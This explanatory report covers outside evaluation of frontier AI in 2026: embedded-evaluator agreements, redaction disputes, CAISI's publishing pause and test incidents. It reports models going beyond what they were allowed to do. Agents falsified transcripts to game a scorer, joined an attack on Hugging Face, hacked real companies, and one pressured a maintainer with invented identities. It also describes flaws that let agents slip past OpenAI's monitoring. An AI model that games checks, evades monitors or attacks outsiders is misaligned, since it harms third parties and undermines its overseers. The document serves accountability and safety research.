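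OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out the larger plan. METR wants to examine (1) internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour, (2) whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm, and (3) how much AI is speeding up the company's research. OpenAI's agreement covers part of the first item.

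A further assessment would address the second by testing OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood had already found new vulnerabilities in that monitoring during a three-week exercise. OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed to the assessment when it made the announcement.

Transluce will start with OpenAI's alignment tests and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). That later work could be the most revealing part of the programme. At Larkfield, evaluators would ask what the managers knew on 8 April and why they kept the release date, which they could not learn from a longer test or a better checkpoint.

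Goodfire, by contrast, will use its tools for studying the inside of models to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. It will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but a firm that helps to fix a training run is poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

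### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The simplest test is to compare the Apollo pilot with METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which Anthropic announced a month earlier and which has a team of the same size.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about subversion |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Employees selected by OpenAI |
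| Information excluded | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
| Right to comment on redactions | Yes | Yes |

An OpenAI employee can talk to most colleagues without permission. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She considered interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Messages can also help with this, since they show what worried staff before anyone knew an outsider would ask.

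Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the investigators examine. It also criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each organisation. This objection is less convincing, because Goodfire's study of a model's internals requires different access from Transluce's study of release decisions. The evaluators' open letter also asked developers to work with several organisations that cover different risks.

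Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assessments, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list.

By 16 November, OpenAI could have followed METR's proposals, the five conditions in the open letter or Anthropic's terms, although nobody has settled on a standard. It had reasons to be cautious, since a company's Slack messages may reveal research secrets unrelated to the assessment. Anthropic presumably faced the same problem and dealt with it by excluding particular kinds of information and letting its staff share the rest.

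OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said more embedded work would follow. Mowshowitz welcomed them as valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange, and hoped they would lead to the access Altman had promised. He also noted that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but not the pledge, because OpenAI restricts the subject, the staff and the records more than "employee-like access" implies.

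The first-phase account could still prove accurate. Readers can judge it by what OpenAI offers when Apollo's four months end, especially whether evaluators can then speak to staff without the company's approval.

### Three dismissals in October

The rules about contact with staff attracted more attention because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak blamed the dismissals on their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

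Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, WXPR reported. His job therefore involved sharing information outside the company, which makes his explanation plausible. It also gave him more opportunities than most employees to share something he should not have. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without knowing what the three disclosed and which rules OpenAI applied.

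After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Korbak was dismissed and has reason to be critical, but the published terms support his description of the work as specific jobs.

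The fear that Balesni described among his former colleagues would be a particular problem for embedded evaluators. Evaluators new to a large company do not know which of its thousands of records matter, so they depend on staff to point them out. The open letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, but its five conditions do not mention the employees who talk to them. METR's October proposal that developers allow private interviews would help, as long as the company could not find out who had said what.

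### Amodei's second essay

By early December, Amodei had published a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. Mowshowitz describes it as a five-part plan for what AI legislation should include, along with steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. The September essay had led to voluntary promises, which each company interpreted in its own way, whereas a law could set the same minimum for all of them.

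Around the same time, OpenAI published figures on how the "perplexity" of its base models had changed over the years, and suggested that the measure could help people understand and pace AI progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. Such figures can show that a company's models are improving faster than its public releases suggest. An embedded evaluator could check that the company had calculated the figures correctly and had not left out its best model.

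## How much of the results should be published?

Evaluators who work inside an AI company learn more than earlier testers could, and more of what they learn is confidential. The public still needs to know their main findings, how certain those findings are, and what is missing. It rarely needs the exact test questions, the instructions that defeated a safeguard, or details of how the company trains its models. The hardest disputes are over sentences that contain both kinds of information.

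### Five reasons for withholding information

A developer, evaluator or government might withhold information because publishing it would help attackers, spoil a test, reveal classified material, expose a trade secret or embarrass someone. The first four reasons each justify a different redaction, but embarrassment does not justify any.

| Reason | What it can justify removing | For how long | Who can judge whether it is real |
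|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Methods and details of a weakness | Until the developer fixes the weakness; for biology, perhaps forever | A specialist with no stake in the release |
| Spoiled tests | Questions, answers and scoring rules | Until the evaluator retires the test | The evaluator, if another tester checks a sample |
| Classified information | Secret sources, and facts that would reveal them | Until the government declassifies them | Someone with a security clearance from outside the agency that classified them |
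| Trade secrets | Details a competitor could use | While they are still useful to a competitor | A technical expert who works for neither the developer nor a competitor |
| Embarrassment | Nothing | – | Anyone who can read the unredacted text |

Some test findings could help attackers. In July 2025 CAISI, the US testing institute, worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new weaknesses. A sophisticated attacker could sometimes have used them to take control of a session. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the weaknesses publicly that September. The two-month wait did readers little harm, whereas immediate publication could have put users at risk. Once a company repairs a software weakness, publishing it is no longer dangerous, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous however long publication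 is delayed.

Publishing a test can spoil it because developers may train their models on the questions, or the models may read about it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had used the published paper about the test to guess how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected it to read their transcripts and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. As far as the investigators knew, OpenAI had never built that check.

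An evaluator can describe a test and still protect it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under this standard, a developer publishes the number of questions and one example question with the model's answer.

Classified information is harder for outsiders to judge. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the science of secret codes, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". If that assessment depends on which codes American intelligence agencies can already break, officials have a good reason to publish only the conclusion. Most readers cannot find out whether it does, but members of Congress with access to the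 evidence could, and American judges can inspect withheld documents in private in freedom-of-information cases.

The Hugging Face investigation also provides an example of trade-secret redaction. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some quantities and part of one agent's name. The limit on quotations has a plausible basis, since a competitor might learn from raw reasoning how OpenAI trains its models. The paraphrases preserved much of the meaning, but readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what an agent had meant.

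Embarrassment is the hardest reason to detect, because a company that wants to avoid it will usually give a different reason. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which deliberately obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. During that time, many patients faced a substantial risk to their hearts. It helps to ask whether the developer would have removed the same information from a favourable report. Suppose Larkfield boasts in its launch announcement that it trained L-5 on 50,000 programming tasks. It cannot credibly call the number of tasks a trade secret when an evaluator reports that L-5 cheated on 400 of them.

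### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. As recently as 5 October, both had wanted strict editorial control. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

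The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. They discussed two other precautions with the evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources. Company employees could watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. A ban like this is reasonable for individuals, but applied to whole organisations it would have prevented METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which it later agreed to do. Observers might protect secrets, but they could also discourage staff from speaking frankly.

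Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they built a working relationship and the evaluators learned how its models work.

OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

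Reuters' sources were anonymous and the talks changed within days, so its account is weak evidence of the final terms. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted the right to approve some reports. The reason it gave better supports a right to comment than a right to approve. If a new evaluator misunderstands how a model works, Anthropic can explain the mistake and the evaluator can correct it. A new evaluator would also find it hard to resist an unreasonable demand, because it has no established relationship with the company and will want to be invited back.

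OpenAI's reply leaves it with more power than it may seem to, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. A company that can remove any confidential information hardly needs to approve the full text. A contract Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a contract, Larkfield could remove the sentence "L-5 altered the automatic checks in 380 of 50,000 training tasks", because it reveals the size of the training set and how Larkfield scores the work. That sentence is also the main evidence that L-5 cheats. Another of Reuters' sources, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said this kind of overlap between confidential information and evidence can lead to arguments and redactions.

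The definition of confidential information therefore matters more than who makes the final decision on the text. Anthropic's published terms for METR, announced a week after the talks reportedly changed, limit redactions to narrow categories, which leaves much less room for a convenient interpretation of what is confidential.

### Two reports on OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research worked on two projects at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The projects overlapped in time, but OpenAI agreed to different publication terms for each.

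| | Hugging Face investigation | Review of OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | Three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August |
| Evaluators | Two from METR and one from Redwood | One from each |
| What the public got | A detailed report on 26 August | A broad summary on 22 October |
| What OpenAI could remove | Any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work | Sensitive information |
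| How evaluators could disclose redactions | A statement at the top of the report, and agreed wording in the text | Not independently |

#### The Hugging Face investigation

To show readers how much OpenAI had removed, the investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to describe each redaction. One footnote, for instance, says that OpenAI removed some quantitative detail. If they could not agree, the investigators could not describe the gap, but they could still warn readers in a summary statement at the top of the report. The published statement says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

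METR had used nearly the same statement that spring in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The statement reveals no secrets, and readers would know from a change in its wording that a company had removed something important.

However, readers cannot learn from it what the investigators themselves chose to leave out or soften. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected their "judgment calls" while drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their claims and conclusions.

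There is good reason to believe the investigators about the main findings. They reported that about 1,200 agents had used a forbidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which evaluators who wanted to spare OpenAI would probably have played down. Emphasis and tone still matter, because people who read only the summary will miss a worrying detail in a footnote. Outsiders cannot tell which passages would have been blunter if METR had not needed OpenAI's cooperation again. The investigators deserve credit for admitting this.

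Limits on the investigation's scope kept more from the public than the redactions did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account by one of the investigators, lists subjects that the agreement with OpenAI excluded, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. A report can have few redactions and still omit the most important questions, because evaluators have nothing to redact on subjects they were not allowed to investigate. In this case, the investigators were free to tell readers what the agreement had excluded.

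#### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the other project, in which the evaluators tested the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by AI agents inside the company. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable it. They had access to the system's code, its internal documentation and the instructions for its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

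METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. An agent could have used one of them to keep hundreds of its recent actions from being monitored. Another could in principle have let a coding agent exceed its restrictions. METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of traffic from agents based on GPT-5.5 or more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The remaining 6% to 25% was outside the system whether or not an agent tried to avoid it.

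OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood had agreed to this, had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, and could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it actually used, but the evaluators had not verified this.

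Much of the longer report should probably stay private because detailed instructions for avoiding the monitors could help a malicious employee. A future model might also read them, as OpenAI's agents read the paper about ExploitGym. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system. The pilot did, however, give readers a figure for monitoring coverage that OpenAI might not otherwise have published.

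But the need to protect the monitors does not explain why the evaluators could not say independently that OpenAI had removed something. Publishing the sentence "OpenAI removed two passages that were important to our conclusions" would not help anyone avoid a monitor. Without the right to publish such a sentence, METR and Redwood could not assure readers that the summary was as complete as their Hugging Face report. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose major redactions, which improves on the terms of this review if the company applies it to all its evaluators.

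### Why did CAISI stop publishing?

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented Trump's new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by *Hindustan Times*, attributed this to people familiar with the matter and named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. CAISI continued to test models and share its results inside the government. The report quoted a reply from a White House spokesperson, who praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

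The officials may have had more than one motive. Cairncross had argued that security concerns should play a larger part in testing, and models such as Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well AI could hack. Others in the administration thought he wanted control over work that CAISI was already doing. Both explanations are plausible, and officials published no reason that outsiders could check.

The pause also reduced what the public could learn from developers' reports. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or the companies may have left out the ones it found, and readers would judge American government testing very differently in each case.

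The original explanation for the pause weakened over time. Officials finished the new testing framework by its 1 August deadline, but on 8 November the institute, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had, however, helped to publish guidance on AI incidents in October.

The same report cited two former officials who said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that officials would alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the White House might bring the institute more influence and money. There was no evidence that anyone had changed a finding, but such evidence would be very hard to get while the findings stayed private.

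### The coalition letter

In August, officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish the new testing framework either, Semafor reported. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller companies and those that release open models generally did not take part in these conversations. In a letter the same month, senators asked the administration which agencies and officials judge a model's risk, and whether independent experts can take part (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

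The 28 organisations that asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework included conservative and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and left-leaning ones such as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts.

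They also gave two practical reasons. A private framework favours the largest companies, because developers who know the rules have an advantage over those who do not. Congress was also considering its own AI law, and its members could not easily make that law consistent with a framework they had not read.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents.

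#### Does security justify the secrecy?

The best argument for the administration is that adversaries would learn from a published framework what the government does and does not check. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* set out this argument in September and noted that the administration had not made it publicly.

A stronger argument for secrecy holds that officials should withhold anything they are unsure about publishing. If they published a threshold for dangerous models that counted only attacks on certain kinds of computer system, criminals would know that nobody in the government had checked whether a newly released model could attack the others. A developer could train its model to score just below the threshold and avoid the review. The threshold might also reveal which attacks American agencies can already carry out. Even facts that seem harmless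 separately might reveal a secret when an expert combines them, and officials cannot withdraw a document after a foreign intelligence service has read it.

The argument is convincing for some parts of a framework and weak for others:

| Part of the framework | Value to an attacker | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| The test and its answers | High | Low |
| The exact threshold | Moderate | Moderate, because developers need to know whether it covers their models |
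| How officials choose the "trusted partners" who get early access | Low, if the partners' names stay private | High, because officials could favour particular companies |
| Who conducts the review and how long it takes | Very low | High |
| What happens if officials find a serious problem | Very low | High |

Members of Congress, for example, cannot judge whether the review could prevent harm unless they know what happens after officials find a serious problem. The coalition's concession about withholding some portions fits this distinction.

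Officials also showed the framework to selected companies, which weakens the case for keeping all of it secret. Either the companies saw everything, and the government was already relying on businesses with thousands of employees to keep its secrets, or officials removed the sensitive parts first and had a version they could probably have published.

Secrecy can also weaken security. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that weren't briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. If they didn't, the government would test fewer models.

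Security officials have a somewhat better case for withholding CAISI's reports. Criminals could learn from a report which model is unusually good at hacking. But defenders can use the same report to prepare, as when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used AISI's December results to warn British organisations. A government institute can also publish success rates while keeping details of its methods private, as AISI did. The security risk could justify removing part of a report, or delaying it until the developer has improved its safeguards, but not stopping reports on every model for months.

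### How to publish part of a finding

Evaluators can publish only part of their results, as an invented example shows. Before Larkfield releases its next model, L-6, a government institute recruits 80 volunteers without laboratory training. Half of them use L-6 without its safeguards and half use internet search. The institute asks each volunteer to write a plan for one difficult step in making a biological weapon, and nobody carries out a plan. Experts judge that 18 of the 40 people who used L-6 wrote a workable plan, compared with 6 of the 40 who used internet search.

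The full report contains other findings, and each needs its own treatment:

| Finding | Reason for withholding it | What the public should get |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 40 plans were workable, compared with 6 of 40 | None that lasts | The numbers |
| The organism and the step involved | Help to attackers | "One difficult step" |
| The task and the experts' marking scheme | Help to attackers, and a spoiled test | A description of the study and a harmless sample question |
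| A jailbreak that gets the same help from L-6 with its safeguards on | Help to attackers | The fact that it existed, after Larkfield blocks it |
| Intelligence about a group that wants such a weapon | Classified information | "Classified information increased our concern" |
| A purchased set of scientific papers that probably gave L-6 this ability | Trade secret | "Part of the training data probably explains the result" |
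| Larkfield's staff saw a similar result in January and did not follow it up | Embarrassment | The whole finding |

#### Conclusions without methods

The institute can publish its conclusion without saying how it reached it, but the conclusion has to be specific. Larkfield and its critics could each claim that "L-6 presents some biological risk" supports their position. If the institute publishes the numbers, readers can see that the success rate rose from 15% to 45%. They can also work out that a study of this size leaves a wide margin of error, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 11 to 49 percentage points.

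McCaslin and colleagues would also have the institute state which results would have led it to conclude that L-6 had a dangerous ability, and which would have ruled this out. Readers could then see whether 18 successes was a narrow or a clear result. If the institute wrote those limits down before the study, they would be hard to change afterwards.

#### Delayed release

While the jailbreak still works, even announcing that L-6 can give this kind of help might attract people who would misuse it. The institute could wait to publish until Larkfield has blocked the jailbreak. It should set a deadline in advance, because a delay without one can outlast its original reason, as CAISI's did. Some security researchers give a company 90 days to fix a weakness before they describe it publicly. The institute could likewise publish the main result on L-6 after 90 days, even if the jailbreak still worked,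 and keep the jailbreak itself private.

Delay is less acceptable if customers are already using the model, since they may need a warning. Larkfield could avoid most of this problem by fixing the safeguards before release.

#### Full reports to a regulator

A regulator can read findings withheld from the public and may be able to order the developer to act. If Larkfield had signed the EU Code of Practice, the AI Office would get as much of the report as confidentiality allowed. It could then learn which organism the institute meant and that Larkfield's staff had not followed up on the January result.

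Under the White House accord, board committees are meant to receive outside auditors' reports and make managers fix problems, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for the committees to meet by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. Such committees could be useful, but directors also have a duty to the company and may prefer to keep a problem from the public. Reporting to a regulator is a poor substitute for publication because the regulator can have its own reasons to stay silent.

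#### A second reviewer

The institute could show the unredacted report to someone with no stake in L-6 and publish that person's view of the redactions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in its own report. Here the institute did the testing, so a biosecurity specialist from another country's institute might be a suitable reviewer.

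The reviewer would be particularly good at detecting redactions meant to avoid embarrassment. Suppose Larkfield wants to remove the January result because it reveals "internal research processes". The reviewer can see that the sentence contains nothing a competitor could use, and can say publicly that one redaction was not justified. This only works if Larkfield cannot choose the reviewer on its own or edit the reviewer's statement. The disadvantage is that when a finding explains how to make part of a weapon, each reviewer is one more person who knows how, so very few people should review such findings.

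#### A statement of limits

Evaluators also need the right to say what they could not see, test or publish. Apollo Research kept this right in its agreement with OpenAI, whereas OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's whole report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Every contract should include this right, because it is the easiest of these measures to adopt and still works when the developer refuses a reviewer or no regulator exists. It should cover limits on the scope of the work as well as redactions.

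For L-6, the institute could publish the following text once Larkfield has blocked the jailbreak:

> Of 40 volunteers who used L-6 without safeguards, 18 wrote a workable plan for one difficult step in making a biological weapon, compared with 6 of 40 who used internet search. Nobody carried out the plans, so we did not test whether volunteers could complete the step in a laboratory. We also found a way to get this help with the safeguards on, and Larkfield has since blocked it. Larkfield's staff saw a similar result in January and did not follow it up. Classified information increased our concern. We have withheld the task and the details of the weapon, and Larkfield removed one passage about its training data. An outside reviewer read the full report and agreed with these redactions.

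## What has gone wrong when testers made mistakes?

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking skills for developers, each disclosed that models had attacked real people or organisations during their tests. Earlier that year, METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, corrected results they had published. In nearly every case, the public learned about the failure from an organisation that was partly responsible for it.

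### AISI's test of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what should have been a routine exercise. The institute wanted to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, so it ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. In ten of these runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
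|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21% of its runs, but this rate doesn't reliably predict how often it would do so again, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left behind, according to OpenAI (2026). A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

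In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also messaged real people to try to persuade them to run harmful code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. None of these people had agreed to take part in a test. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

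#### Who configured what

The agents did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI wrote that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. But AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

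AISI had also set up the task wrongly in a number of runs, so the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond the rules. This only partly explains the misbehaviour, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it was too slow to reconsider. It had some warning that agents were doing things their testers had not intended. In April, it reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Neither result involved an attack on outsiders.

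The institute's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had already continued for three days because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. OpenAI says AISI told it about GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement only on 3 August. AISI worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted. Eastern Eye reported that AISI suspended tests of Mythos and informed the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

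#### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, when it published an update on its security. The update covers the three areas in which the institute had promised changes in August:

- **Internet controls.** AISI undertook to limit what an agent in a cyber range can reach, as it already did in all its other evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.
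- **Real-time monitoring.** A new system is meant to flag or block actions outside the test while the test is running.
- **Test design.** Testers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and should limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

AISI needs all three because each has gaps. For example, a network rule that lets an agent download tools from a code-sharing site might also let it post there. A monitor could catch the post, but only if it could distinguish a harmful post from the thousands of other things the agent does.

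The October update also described remaining work. In August, AISI had still been searching its past evaluations for possible missed cases of similar behaviour and discussing the scope of an independent review with METR. On 23 October, AISI published its own investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. AISI's Zero Energy test also had a setup mistake, despite careful preparation. The mistake affected the measurement, but there were no reports of harm to outsiders.

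### The tests that involved Irregular

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked real organisations in tests that Irregular built. Unlike AISI, Irregular and its clients had meant their tests to have no internet access.

Anthropic disclosed the first cases on 30 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In the remaining run, an internal research model attacked the third organisation but stopped once it identified the target as real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident,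 from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* notes that OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August, the same day as AISI. One of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. The press reported Meta's case a day or two later. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and other outlets.

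#### Whose mistake was it?

The shared-name incident resulted from two mistakes. Irregular's engineers invented a company name for the test without noticing that it matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to "human oversight" and explains that the firm normally checks its fictional names. The match would have been harmless if the test environment had been isolated from the internet, as the models were told it was.

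The companies describe this second mistake differently. In a statement carried by CTV News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It accepted that both could have prevented the incidents by checking every connection beforehand, monitoring the logs as the tests ran or reading more transcripts. Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Its promise to document each test's setup more clearly with its clients is consistent with Anthropic's description. None of the three companies said in these statements who last changed the setting, or when.

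Anthropic had written in the instructions that there was no internet access. If its staff had tried to open an ordinary website from inside the environment before the first run, they would probably have found the fault in minutes. When a developer hires a specialist tester, each may assume the other has done this check.

#### Fast disclosure after slow detection

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
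| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems. |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later disclosed in July takes place. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has breached its systems. |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its own models were responsible. |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its old transcripts and stops its hacking tests. |
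| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents. |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations, one of which it cannot reach. |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account. |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account. |
| 5–6 August | The press reports Meta's case and Meta confirms it. |

Anthropic published its findings six days after it identified the incidents, and OpenAI published six days after hearing from Irregular. But at least one attack had gone unnoticed for about three months by then, and the January attack for longer. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and Irregular learned from a client about the problem in its own test environment.

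Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to find. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of any hacking test are full of suspicious activity. The firm also works fast, typically completing an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong and staff read 200 transcripts chosen at random, they have a 2% chance of reading that run's transcript.

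This is a good explanation of why reading transcripts failed, but staff could have discovered that the environment was connected to the internet by testing the connection, without having to find a rare transcript. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying Irregular should have solved the problem before it offered testing services.

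#### One incident or several?

Irregular published its account later in August, after its clients had published theirs. It wrote that all the disclosures concerned the same underlying issue, from a single evaluation scenario, and were "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The open internet connection was a common cause, but the shared company name cannot explain the malicious software that Mythos 5 published.

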